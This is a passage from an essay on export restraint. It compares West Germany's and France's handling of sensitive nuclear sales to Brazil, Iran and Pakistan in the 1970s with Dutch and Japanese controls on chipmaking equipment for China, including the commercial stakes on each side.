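West Germany therefore exercised restraint before the contract was signed, by selling the unproven nozzle and withholding a better technology. This restraint did not appear in the contract. The Brazilians soon regretted accepting the nozzle. In February 1978 President Ernesto Geisel and his nuclear advisers discussed asking West Germany for centrifuges after all. According to the Wilson Center's summary of the meeting, Geisel and his foreign minister would even consider joining the NPT to get them.

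### Safeguards on plants and know-how

West Germany, Brazil and the IAEA concluded the safeguards agreement on 26 February 1976. The French version, the IAEA's *Texte de l'accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976), bars the use of supplied items for nuclear weapons, for any other military purpose or for "any other nuclear explosive device". The last phrase mattered because India had called its 1974 test peaceful, and US officials believed that Brazil wanted the same option.

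The agreement also covers know-how. It applies to any plant that Brazil designed, built or operated with German technical information, and to the nuclear material from such a plant. Since it would be hard to prove where an engineer had learned something, inspectors were to treat any Brazilian plant as based on German information if it used essentially the same physical or chemical process as the transferred technology. This rule applied for 20 years after the parties notified the IAEA of the first transfer in a given field.

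This partly answered the US objection that Brazil could copy what it bought. Inspections would have covered a second nozzle plant, but not a centrifuge plant that Brazil developed by itself. The system also relied on Brazil to declare the copies. If Bonn suspected that Brazil had left one out, it had to consult the Brazilian government, and the two governments had to inform the IAEA of any disagreement.

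Chancellor Schmidt told an audience in Washington that Brazil had accepted greater obligations than the NPT would have imposed. The agreement did impose greater obligations on know-how, but unlike the NPT, it did not cover Brazilian facilities that had no link to German supplies.

Vest called the safeguards "quite stringent", given the decision to sell sensitive technology at all, but he was concerned about who would run the plants. Washington wanted the supplier to share in managing them, as a further check on misuse. Bonn had spoken of joint ventures, but Vest found no mention of them in the agreement. He expected German involvement to consist largely of training, after which Brazil would have a complete fuel cycle under national control. Cleary, however, credits the Ford administration with persuading Bonn to take part in managing the enrichment project. Vest wrote within weeks of the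 signing, before the companies had settled the details, so later arrangements may have met some of his concern.

### What Bonn renounced in June 1977

The main concession Washington won on the signed contract was a delay. Schmidt held back the blueprints for the plants over the winter of 1976–77 to avoid presenting Carter with a fait accompli, then at the end of March approved sending them. On 7 April Bonn confirmed that the sale would proceed.

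In mid-June the West German government announced that it would license no further exports of reprocessing plants and technology. Schmidt told Carter that "existing contracts and their application will not be affected by this decision". Brazil's pilot reprocessing plant therefore stayed on order. Before Geisel's visit to West Germany in 1978, the CIA reported that both governments remained committed to the pilot enrichment and reprocessing plants, despite serious difficulties in Brazil's nuclear programme.

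Hilfrich and Cleary describe the June declaration as concerning reprocessing, and neither mentions a similar promise on enrichment, the other route to weapons material. The lack of such a promise mattered less for centrifuges, which Bonn could export only with Dutch and British consent, but it left the government free, at least on paper, to license another nozzle plant.

### The secret letters to Iran

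West Germany did lose one prospective customer because of the declaration. On 4 July 1976 Hans Hilger Haunschild of the research ministry and Akbar Etemad, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had signed a nuclear cooperation treaty that opened the way for Kraftwerk Union to build two reactors in Iran. The treaty referred only broadly to the fuel cycle and did not mention enrichment or reprocessing by name, so it drew much less criticism than the Brazilian agreement.

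According to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*, West Germany and Iran agreed in secret letters that cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing would begin in ten years at the earliest. The letters said that Iran might find it necessary to build enrichment and reprocessing plants once several power stations were running and after consulting Bonn. They added, "The German side is prepared to co-operate with Iran in these areas."

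West Germany promised Iran less than it had promised Brazil, although the Wilson Center concludes that it granted both a full fuel cycle. Brazil had a binding agreement that named the technologies and obliged Bonn to license them, whereas Iran had a conditional statement of willingness about something that could not start before about 1986. But Iran belonged to the NPT and Brazil did not, so Bonn's usual argument from Article IV was stronger for the Iranian sale, which it chose to hide.

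Hilfrich reports that Bonn quietly dropped its plans for nuclear cooperation with Iran after June 1977, while the Wilson Center says the treaty lapsed with the Iranian revolution of 1979. Most likely, Bonn gave up the sensitive part in 1977 and the revolution ended the rest. Either way, West Germany gave up a possible order that was still years away.

### The partners in Urenco

Brazil would need enriched uranium from abroad until its nozzle plant worked, and the agreement relied on Urenco to supply it. Urenco enriched uranium in Britain and the Netherlands with centrifuges assembled in West Germany. Any transfer of nuclear material needed the consent of all three governments, so Britain and the Netherlands could block deliveries to Brazil even though they had not signed the agreement.

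Britain made a "fairly strong" protest in April 1975, when West Germany asked to export enrichment technology through Urenco. The British were easier to satisfy about supplying fuel, especially once Brazil had accepted the safeguards agreement. In October 1976 Urenco's joint government committee agreed to supply fuel for the German-built reactors. Two months later the Dutch government reversed its position and demanded tougher terms. Its foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, said that the Netherlands wanted no part, even indirectly, in the German-Brazilian agreement.

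At first the Dutch would supply Brazil only if it joined the NPT. They argued that even under full safeguards Brazil could use a reprocessing plant to make a "crude explosive device". Bandarra finds that they also had a more practical motive, the fear that Washington would retaliate if they helped Brazil. Urenco's planned plant at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands, would need American uranium, and its finances were already uncertain. The Dutch proposed to hold back the export authorisation until Almelo was built.

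The hardest question was what would happen to the plutonium. Brazil's reactors would produce some from Urenco's uranium, and the German reprocessing plant could separate it. The IAEA's statute provided for international custody of such material, but no system for it existed. Brazil refused to host a store that was not fully subject to Brazilian law.

In 1978 the governments agreed that Brazil would store the plutonium at home under West German supervision and IAEA safeguards, and that Dutch and British officials could visit on request. Brazil would re-export reprocessed material only with West Germany's consent, and West Germany would notify the Dutch of every movement. According to Hilfrich, the governments had reached an earlier compromise in late 1977, but a new Dutch government then questioned it. The final terms must date from after 11 May 1978, when a British minister told parliament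 that the talks were continuing (Hansard, 1978).

The Dutch delayed the fuel for well over a year and obtained stricter conditions, but they did not stop the supply. Their objection to centrifuge exports probably restricted Brazil more. The historians of the Brazilian sale do not compare it with the chip dispute, but the two are similar in one respect. The Dutch had a say over West German exports because West Germany depended on jointly owned technology, and the United States now claims a say over exports of Dutch scanners because they contain US technology.

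### The French cases

France agreed in 1975 to sell South Korea a pilot reprocessing plant. President Park Chung-hee had secretly decided in December 1974 to pursue nuclear weapons, and the United States put most of its effort into changing his mind. Cleary dates South Korea's cancellation to December 1975 and says France went along with it. Because the buyer withdrew, the case is weak evidence of French willingness to refuse a customer.

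In December 1976 a newly created French council on nuclear exports announced that France would sell no more reprocessing plants. Like the West German declaration six months later, the announcement did not cancel an existing deal, in this case with Pakistan. But France, unlike West Germany, soon began to look for a way out of its deal. Within two months French officials told their West German counterparts that they would give up the Pakistani contract if Carter could persuade Pakistan to agree.

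Pakistan did not agree, and by late October 1977 the French foreign ministry had decided to stop the deal anyway. According to Hilfrich's archival account, the French foreign minister told his American, British and West German colleagues only of a "delay" in July 1978, and the cancellation did not become public until late August. Histories that date the end of the contract to 1977 and those that date it to 1978 may therefore describe the same decision.

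France stayed in the reprocessing business. Instead of selling foreign customers their own plants, it proposed to offer them a complete fuel service. West Germany had no comparable service to offer Brazil, so renouncing exports of reprocessing plants left the two suppliers in different commercial positions.

### What the 1978 guidelines required

The London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had meanwhile agreed on common rules. *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010) dates the text to 21 September 1977. Fifteen governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, sent it to the IAEA on 11 January 1978, and the agency published it that February in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). Each government stated that it had decided to follow the principles when considering nuclear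 exports, but the text was not a treaty.

The firmest rules concern the terms of a sale. Before supplying anything on a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment, a government was to obtain:

- a formal assurance from the buyer's government excluding any nuclear explosive device
- IAEA safeguards on the items supplied
- physical protection against theft and unauthorised use
- a promise that any later recipient would give the same assurances

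Stricter terms applied to enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants. The buyer had to accept safeguards on later plants of the same type and could not pass the technology on without the supplier's consent. The guidelines presume that a later plant is a copy if it starts up within a set period, which must be at least 20 years from the first plant's start. The Brazilian agreement counted its 20 years from the first notified transfer of information, so the new rule would normally last longer, because a plant takes years to build. The guidelines also prohibit a buyer from using a supplied enrichment plant, or a copy of it, to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.

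The guidelines are much weaker on whether to sell such plants at all. Governments are asked only to "exercise restraint" when they transfer sensitive plants, the know-how for them or material that could go into weapons. If they do sell an enrichment or reprocessing plant, they are to encourage the buyer to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation instead of purely national ownership. The text does not define restraint or set a penalty for a supplier that shows none.

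The guidelines also do not require safeguards on everything nuclear in the buying country. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia each asked for this requirement in separate letters. Hilfrich found that West German officials had expected France and Britain to reject it. Japan, Belgium and Switzerland could not yet apply even the agreed text in full, and told the IAEA that they lacked the laws to control technology transfers. Italy stressed that its rights under Article IV of the NPT were unaffected.

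A sale like the Brazilian one could therefore have met the guidelines with fairly small changes, such as the 20 percent limit and the longer period for copies. In July 1975 Vest had already judged the Brazilian sale's safeguards consistent with what the suppliers were likely to agree, except perhaps on supplier participation. Only the national declarations ruled out another reprocessing sale, and France and West Germany had made these separately and could withdraw them separately.

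### Cancelling, renouncing and adding conditions

"Gave up sensitive exports" can mean that a supplier cancelled a signed contract, renounced future ones or added conditions to a sale that went ahead. These actions differ in what the supplier lost and what the buyer was denied.

Only France cancelled a contract against the buyer's wishes, and only with Pakistan. Cancellation is the clearest sign that a government is putting security before an existing sale, but it also takes away something the buyer was counting on and gives other customers a reason to doubt the supplier's word. According to a 1983 CIA report that Bandarra cites, West Germany cared deeply about its reputation as a supplier of high-quality nuclear technology.

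France and West Germany both renounced future reprocessing exports. A government can do this without breaking existing commitments, and the cost is hard to measure because the lost orders might never have come. Iran was a real but distant prospect for West Germany. Renouncing future exports does not affect plants already under contract, so the June 1977 declaration did not resolve Washington's original complaint about Brazil.

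Conditions were the most common form of restraint. West Germany accepted them in the safeguards agreement of 1976, the Dutch demanded further conditions for Urenco's fuel, and all 15 suppliers adopted a common set in 1978. Exporters find conditions the easiest form of restraint to accept because they preserve the sale, but the buyer still gets the technology. West Germany also refused to sell Brazil the centrifuge in order to sell it the jet nozzle instead. This substitution does not fit neatly into any of these categories, but it may have held Brazil back more than any inspection clause did.

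Historians who seem to disagree about whether the US succeeded are often judging different acts, so more than one can be correct. Hilfrich counts the Brazilian affair as a failure for Carter because Bonn never cancelled the contract. McGoldrick credits US pressure with the French and West German declarations, which concerned future sales.

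## What the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling and what they still sold

The Netherlands has refused since 2019 to allow exports of EUV scanners to China. For other advanced tools, the Dutch and Japanese governments publish lists of equipment that needs an export licence and judge each application separately. They rarely discuss individual decisions, so the machines that need a licence are easier to identify than the ones China can still get.

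### EUV scanners since 2019

The Dutch government stopped EUV sales by no longer granting ASML the licences it needed. Laurens Dassen, an opposition member of parliament, later described this as a refusal, under US pressure, to renew licences. *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), a record from the lower house (Tweede Kamer), contains his written questions and the answers of the trade minister, Reinette Klever, who declined to discuss talks with other governments.

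In June 2026 senior US officials told Bloomberg that an advanced ASML machine might have reached China despite the restrictions. According to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026), ASML denied the accusation and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, by then the trade minister, called the Dutch checks extremely robust. The next month he told parliament the Dutch authorities were not taking enforcement action at that point. His written answers, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), leave open whether Washington had shared any evidence, so the accusation remains unproven.

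### The unpublished understanding of January 2023

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan did not publish their January 2023 agreement, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. People with knowledge of the agreement confirmed to CSIS that it met both of Washington's main requests, on advanced lithography and on substitutes for US tools.

The understanding did not itself change export rules, so each ally had to act under its own law. CSIS inferred from the US controls that the agreed limit covered both EUV and immersion DUV. But the Dutch rule that followed covered only the newer immersion scanners. Either the understanding was narrower than CSIS thought, or the Dutch carried it out in stages.

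### Japan's list of July 2023

Japan acted first, announcing in March 2023 that exporters of 23 types of chipmaking tool would need a licence from July. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* mentions tools for deposition, etching, heat treatment, cleaning, growing crystal layers, and coating and inspecting photomasks. Japan's list also includes lithography machines that perform at least as well as 193-nanometre DUV. It covers products made by Nikon, Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Advantest, and spans many more production steps than the first Dutch list because Japanese firms make more kinds of tool.

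The trade ministry decides on the licences. Its minister at the time, Yasutoshi Nishimura, expected the rule to have little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. He may have meant that few of their sales involved listed tools, or that the ministry would approve most applications. It is hard to tell which without approval figures for China. In 2024 Japan added to the list scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, a newer design for the most advanced processors.

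### The Dutch licence rule of September 2023

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls in a letter to parliament in March 2023. She said they aimed to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, prevent unwanted strategic dependencies, and maintain Dutch technological leadership. The order she signed in June, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), cites only public security as its grounds, warning that advanced chips could contribute to military systems and weapons of mass destruction.

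The order took effect on 1 September 2023. An exporter applies to Dutch customs and names the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract. The trade minister grants or refuses the licence, can attach conditions to it, and can later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. Officials often decide on the minister's behalf, and their seniority depends on the type of application and the destination country, according to the ministry's answers to a Dutch television programme (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025).

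For 193-nanometre scanners, the order sets two technical limits. One is a resolution of 45 nanometres or less, which it calculates as follows:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a dry scanner using 193-nanometre light cannot resolve features smaller than about 48 nanometres and falls outside the rule. ASML's immersion scanners, which put water under the lens, reach an aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of about 36 nanometres, which is within the rule's resolution limit.

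The other limit separates newer immersion machines from older ones by overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer. In 2023 the rule applied only to immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less.

ASML confirmed that it would need permission to ship its Twinscan NXT:2000i and later models, according to van Gerven's article *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* in the trade publication Bits&Chips. Van Gerven added that the government was widely expected to refuse licences for Chinese customers. The licence requirement was therefore likely to work as a ban on selling these machines to Chinese customers.

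The order also covered several tools for depositing thin layers, some made by the Dutch company ASM, and the protective films for EUV photomasks. It included specially designed parts, software and technical know-how. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards. Those figures are for all destinations outside the EU, so they are little help in estimating sales to China.

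### How repeated patterning works

An immersion scanner's limit of 36 nanometres applies to each exposure, so engineers divide a denser pattern among several. Suppose a layer needs parallel lines whose centres are 40 nanometres apart, while one exposure can reliably print lines only 80 nanometres apart. The factory can proceed like this:

1. Engineers split the design between two photomasks, with every other line on each, so that the lines on each mask are 80 nanometres apart.
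2. The scanner prints the first mask, and an etching tool cuts its lines into a temporary layer above the circuit.
3. A coating tool applies fresh resist, and the scanner prints the second mask with its lines midway between the existing ones.
4. The etching tool cuts these lines into the same temporary layer, where the lines are now 40 nanometres apart.
5. A last etch transfers the whole pattern to the layer below.

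The second exposure has to land almost exactly between the first set of lines. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide, an error of 2 nanometres makes one gap 18 nanometres and the next 22. An overlay error of 2.40 nanometres is 12 percent of the intended gap, compared with 7.5 percent for an error of 1.50. Overlay is a sensible basis for the Dutch rule because it affects how well a machine suits this kind of work.

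Another method, self-aligned double patterning, depends less on overlay. The factory prints lines 80 nanometres apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, each of which leaves behind two upright strips of film. The strips are 40 nanometres apart, and repeating the process halves the distance again. The thickness of the film sets the position of the strips, rather than a second exposure. The factory still needs further exposures to cut the strips where the circuit requires a break.

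Both methods require more deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. In his questions to Klever, Dassen argued that Chinese firms could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only if they also used very advanced American etching equipment, which US companies could sell to China until October 2022. He was making a political point about US policy, but his argument is technically sound. Restrictions on scanners work better when China also lacks the best tools for the other steps.

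EUV light makes much of this unnecessary. By the same formula, an EUV scanner with a typical aperture of 0.33 can print features of about 10 nanometres in one exposure. But repeated patterning is good enough for some advanced chips. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV.

Immersion DUV became the main dispute because a factory can use the same scanner to print 28-nanometre chips for cars and appliances with single exposures, or to make processors for AI with several exposures per layer. A Dutch official therefore has to judge what the buyer will do with the machine over many years. Refusing every sale would remove that uncertainty but end a large trade in machines for ordinary chips.

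### Older immersion scanners from September 2024

On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The order, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), published in the Staatscourant, gives these thresholds without naming the machines affected, which were ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The ministry extended the requirement because, it said, these machines too could help make advanced chips for military use.

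ASML already needed US licences to export this equipment. The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines* reported that the company could now apply to the Dutch authorities instead. The extension therefore changed who decided on licences at least as much as which machines needed them. NBC Miami reported that ASML called the extension a "technical change" and expected no effect on its financial outlook for 2024.

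The Dutch move may have made some sales easier, if officials in The Hague were more willing to approve them than officials in Washington. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the ministry promised to assess each application separately and stressed that "this is not an export ban". It expected nine applications at first, then five a year. ASML's calm response could reflect continued approvals, but it could also reflect sales the company had already given up because of the US rules.

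The 2023 order gave companies two months' notice, but the 2024 order took effect the day after publication. The ministry wanted to spare the industry significant disadvantages. The short notice also left Chinese customers no time to place orders before the Dutch rule applied.

### Dutch additions since 2025

Another order, the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It added several kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment, as well as:

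- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers
- measuring systems that check overlay to within 0.5 nanometres
- equipment that raises the output of a listed scanner by at least 1 percent
- software that optimises photomask patterns for DUV lithography

The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) described the additions as "a very limited number of technologies and goods". But they match the needs of repeated patterning, in which a factory prints a layer in several exposures and so has to measure alignment more often and use more scanner time for each wafer. The limit on output upgrades could also affect scanners that China already owns, because faster machines can make up for some of the time that the extra exposures take.

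In November 2025 the Netherlands removed the newer immersion scanners from its national control list because the European Commission had added them to the EU's common list of dual-use goods, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The change did not loosen the controls, since all EU members now require a licence for these scanners. The older immersion scanners, whose control remains a Dutch decision, stayed on the national list, as did most of the tools added in April 2025.

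In 2026 Dutch ministers mostly defended these rules against US demands for stricter ones. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, June 2026) described ASML's exports of immersion DUV equipment to China as only partially restricted.

### Why neither government named China

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans without mentioning China or any agreement with the United States, partly because they feared retaliation. Nishimura said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that the controls would have consequences, and Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of rare-earth technology. The purpose of the rules was still clear, but leaving China unnamed let both governments present them as ordinary security measures.

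The wish to avoid such reprisals has probably grown since. The Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026) describes a Chinese decree that provides for a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws. A Dutch firm that follows a neutral Dutch rule is easier to defend against that charge than one that follows a US demand.

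The law provided another reason. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), Sjoerdsma told parliament that the EU's dual-use regulation requires country-neutral controls and a separate assessment of each application. The Wassenaar Arrangement, on which the allies base much of their export control, also rules out measures directed against any state or group of states. Japan relied on a 1949 trade law that refers broadly to international peace and security, so it did not need to identify a threat.

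These legal limits only partly explain the silence about China. Allen and Goldston point out that European governments can use sanctions to restrict trade with particular organisations. Doing so against Chinese chipmakers would require political will. Even under a neutral rule, a Dutch official can approve a scanner for Taiwan and refuse the same model for China because the end users differ.

Country-neutral rules add paperwork for sales to friendly countries. Japan's rule applies to every destination and the Dutch rule to every destination outside the EU, so on paper both cover more destinations than the US controls on China. But the Dutch technology magazine Computable described the 2024 extension as aimed mainly at exports to China.

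### What remained open in late 2026

Chinese chipmakers could still buy or obtain a good deal from the two allies:

- **Dry DUV and older scanners:** The Dutch resolution limit excludes these machines, which still print many of the layers in advanced chips as well as ordinary ones.
- **Less advanced immersion scanners:** Models with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres could go to China with a Dutch licence. Models with a worse overlay did not need one under the Dutch list.
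- **Servicing:** ASML could maintain machines in China, subject to licences for some of what it supplied.
- **Parts:** The Dutch rule covers parts specially designed for listed equipment, so general-purpose components and parts for unlisted machines remained available.
- **Tools outside the lists:** Dutch and Japanese firms could sell these without a licence under the new rules, in many cases even to a factory making advanced chips.

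According to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026), ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026, so the Dutch had not ended the trade.

Scanners need regular repairs, spare parts and software, so limits on servicing can affect the many ASML machines China already owns. Klever explained in October 2024 that the Dutch rules control servicing by extending a scanner's licence requirement to the special parts, software and technology used to maintain it. She added that requiring a licence did not mean refusing it. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would set a presumption of denial for servicing at certain Chinese factories.

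The last gap on the list, in end-use and end-user controls, is probably the most important after immersion DUV. US rules restrict even ordinary tools depending on what the factory makes. Allen and Goldston found that allied end-use controls generally concern weapons of mass destruction and military applications. They also found no allied government that had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies under end-user controls like those of the United States. A Japanese supplier could therefore send an unlisted cleaning machine to a plant that its American competitor could not supply, unless another rule applied. If the January 2023 understanding did prohibit replacing US tools, much of the effort to prevent it depended on private persuasion or on lists that could never name every useful machine.

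### Cancelled sales, renounced sales and conditions

The chip controls mostly combine two kinds of restraint seen in the nuclear case, giving up some sales and placing conditions on others, though the governments describe almost all of it as conditions. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of records, since the Dutch and Japanese measures do not mention the nuclear sales.

The refusal of EUV licences comes closest to renouncing future sales. But unlike France and West Germany in 1976 and 1977, the Dutch government made no general declaration that it would stop exporting the technology, and it still lets ASML sell EUV scanners elsewhere. If Dassen is right that the government declined to renew licences ASML already held, the decision also resembled a cancellation, because the company had reason to expect it could deliver.

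The rules for newer immersion scanners appear to allow conditional sales but probably work as a refusal for Chinese buyers. Licensing for older models is closer to a truly conditional sale, though its resemblance to the nuclear guidelines is limited. A buyer of nuclear equipment accepted IAEA inspections for years after delivery, while a Dutch licence depends mainly on what officials can learn about the end user before they grant it. The minister can require safeguards on delivery and use, but the Dutch order does not create an international inspectorate to visit Chinese factories.

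The closest parallel may be West Germany's sale of enrichment technology to Brazil. West Germany withheld the centrifuge and sold the jet nozzle, which needed many more steps to achieve the same result. The Netherlands withholds EUV and newer immersion scanners but licenses exports of older immersion scanners, which need repeated patterning to make advanced chips. In both cases the supplier kept some of the trade by offering a less efficient method. But chipmakers had years of experience with immersion scanners, while the nozzle was unproven, so China has a much better chance than Brazil did of getting what it wants from the technology it can buy.

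## How large the commercial losses were

The sales a supplier would lose by giving Washington everything it asked for (the value at risk) can be much larger than the sales it has actually lost. West Germany kept its Brazilian contract, so restraint cost it almost nothing, although the value at risk was enormous. ASML still sells scanners to China, so its billions of euros in annual Chinese sales do not show that restraint has cost the chip allies far more than it cost the nuclear suppliers.

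### What the Brazilian contract was worth

Hilfrich values the agreement at 12 billion marks, which made it the largest export deal West Germany had ever signed. *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (Gall 1976) gives a range of $2–8 billion for two to eight reactors, or 6–24 billion marks at the rate of three marks to the dollar that Gall uses elsewhere. At his prices, 12 billion marks would buy about four reactors, twice the number Brazil had probably committed to buying.

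Neither author gives a separate price for the enrichment and reprocessing plants, the only parts of the deal Washington objected to. If Brazil had been willing to buy the reactors alone, giving up those plants would have cost the seller a fraction of the contract's total value. West German officials said Brazil was not willing, and Gall's account of the market supports them. He writes that German and French manufacturers, still marginal in the industry, offered sensitive plants as "sweeteners" to win reactor orders over American rivals, who could not legally match the offer. On this account, the plants were worth more to the seller for the reactors they helped to sell than for their own price, and giving them up put the whole contract at risk.

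The industry's dependence on exports made the order more valuable. The figure of 40 percent for home demand came from the negotiator Peter Hermes, the deal's strongest advocate in the foreign ministry, and may be somewhat low. It is hard to reconcile with the government's plans at the time, which Gall reports were to build some 40 power stations and raise nuclear power's share of electricity from 7 percent in 1974 to 45 percent in 1985. But the US ambassador in Bonn, who had no reason to help Hermes make his case, also thought the home market too small for what the industry could build, partly because of a growing anti-nuclear movement.

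Schmidt told the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that the jobs at stake were "extraordinarily important" to him personally, but Hilfrich does not report what job figure Schmidt used. Gall writes that the deal secured 13,000 jobs at Kraftwerk Union, the reactor builder, and would bring contracts to some 300 German firms. Most of these jobs already existed, so the number lost without the deal would have depended on whether Kraftwerk Union could find other customers, which was doubtful in the slump of the mid-1970s. The West German government also valued the order as an economic stimulus.

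The deal also promised benefits beyond its price. Brazil's state nuclear company was to pay for turning the jet nozzle from a pilot project into an industrial process. Urenco expected to sell the first fuel, and Hermes objected to an American offer of guaranteed uranium for Brazil partly because it would compete with Urenco. The government had spent 15 billion marks on nuclear research, at least half of it basic research, and a leading German weekly wrote that the spending would finally pay off.

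But the West German state was paying for part of the sale. According to Gall, five large banks lent $1 billion for the first two reactors at below-market interest, and the government took on the entire financial risk. The Kreditanstalt für Wiederaufbau, a state development bank, was to finance half of the debt at 7.25 percent. At the prices Gall gives, the loans covered about half the cost of the two reactors. Brazil was a risky borrower because it was the developing world's largest oil importer and had been short of foreign currency since oil prices rose in 1973.

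Reactor exports also did not reliably make money. Gall quotes a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission which found that manufacturers had sold many early plants below cost to establish themselves. According to the study, it was common knowledge in the industry that German, American and Canadian firms had "lost their shirts" on their first sales to Argentina, India and Pakistan. Kraftwerk Union may have expected to do better in Brazil, where it hoped for a series of orders. Still, the 12 billion marks was the value of the work the contract would have brought, and the profit was certainly much smaller.

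### What West Germany and France lost

Restraint delayed West Germany's Brazilian contract by a few months. The programme later shrank a great deal, but Hilfrich attributes this partly to Brazil's financial difficulties and concludes that the agreement failed because of money troubles unrelated to the dispute. The agreement's most tangible result was one reactor, which began operating only in 2000. Even cancelling the contract in 1977 would have cost German firms much less than 12 billion marks, because Brazil never bought most of what it had agreed to buy.

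The June 1977 declaration may have cost more, in orders that were never placed. If offers of sensitive plants helped win reactor orders, a supplier that stopped offering reprocessing plants could also expect to lose some reactor sales. The risk was real in Iran, where a US deal to build eight power stations stalled in 1976 because Iran insisted on the right to reprocess its own spent fuel. Iran might have turned to a more accommodating supplier, as Brazil had.

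There were few such customers, however. Gall cites an IAEA forecast that Brazil, India, Iran and Mexico would account for more than half of the developing world's nuclear capacity by 2000. According to the study for the Atomic Energy Commission, the forecast of even this limited market was too optimistic, because planners had overestimated electricity demand and ignored shortages of foreign currency. Brazil's experience suggests the study was right. West Germany was therefore giving up an advantage in a market that turned out to be much smaller than its manufacturers had hoped.

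France cancelled its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. Hilfrich gives no price for the plant, so the gross loss is uncertain, but France probably lost little overall, or even gained over time. French officials realised that reprocessing other countries' fuel in France would earn more than selling them plants, which would have made those customers self-sufficient and turned them into competitors. US plans to stop new reprocessing plants did not cover France's existing ones, so they protected this business.

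That helps explain why France could tell West German officials that commercial considerations "always have to take a backseat". France's reactor industry was also profitable at home. West Germany had neither advantage, so it stood to lose more from the same promise.

### Two ways of counting ASML's sales

Press reports put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at either 29 or 33 percent, depending on which sales are counted. Customers in China accounted for 29.1 percent of total net sales, which include servicing, spare parts and upgrades, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report. The 33 percent, as TrendForce notes, is China's share of net system sales, which cover only machines. Caixin Global (2026) calls the 33 percent a share of total sales, which overstates ASML's dependence on China.

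The same confusion affects the figures for 2024, when China took 36.1 percent of total sales and, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, 41 percent of system sales. Multiplying the shares by the totals in ASML's *Financial performance*, from the same annual report, gives the amounts in euros:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's total sales | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion | €44–45 billion |
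| China's share of total sales | 36.1% | 29.1% | about 20% |
| Total sales to China | €10.2 billion | €9.5 billion | €7–9 billion |
| China's share of system sales | 41% | 33% | – |
| System sales to China | €8.9 billion | €8.1 billion | – |

ASML's total sales to China exceeded its system sales there by about €1.4 billion in 2025. The difference is roughly what ASML earned from maintaining and upgrading machines that Chinese factories already owned, which is the business that the MATCH Act's limits on servicing would threaten first.

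The forecast for 2026 needs a wide range because ASML's outlook changed during the year. In January the company expected China to provide about 20 percent of total sales of €34–39 billion, or about €7–8 billion. By October it expected total sales of €44–45 billion. If China's share is still 20 percent, its purchases will be about €9 billion. If Chinese customers buy only what ASML expected in January, their share will be about 15–18 percent.

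China's falling share of ASML's sales also overstates the fall in trade. The share dropped by seven percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but sales to China fell by only €0.7 billion, or 7 percent. If they had stayed at €10.2 billion, China's share would still have fallen by about five points, to about 31 percent, because ASML sold much more to other countries.

Sources disagree on how much of the remaining fall was due to export controls. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2025 decline to US and Dutch rules, but ASML's annual report describes its DUV business in China that year as stronger than anticipated. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted a significant decline in "China customer demand" in 2026, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip 'signficantly' in 2026* (2025). ASML has an interest in playing down the effect of the rules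 to investors, but export controls alone do not explain the timing well, because both Dutch rules on immersion scanners were in force before 2025 began and sales that year still beat the company's forecast.

### Stockpiling and the order backlog

Export controls can raise sales before they reduce them. A chipmaker that expects to lose access to certain machines has good reason to buy them early and to buy more than it needs for the coming year. The toolmaker then records several years' demand at once, so its reported sales may peak just as the restriction begins.

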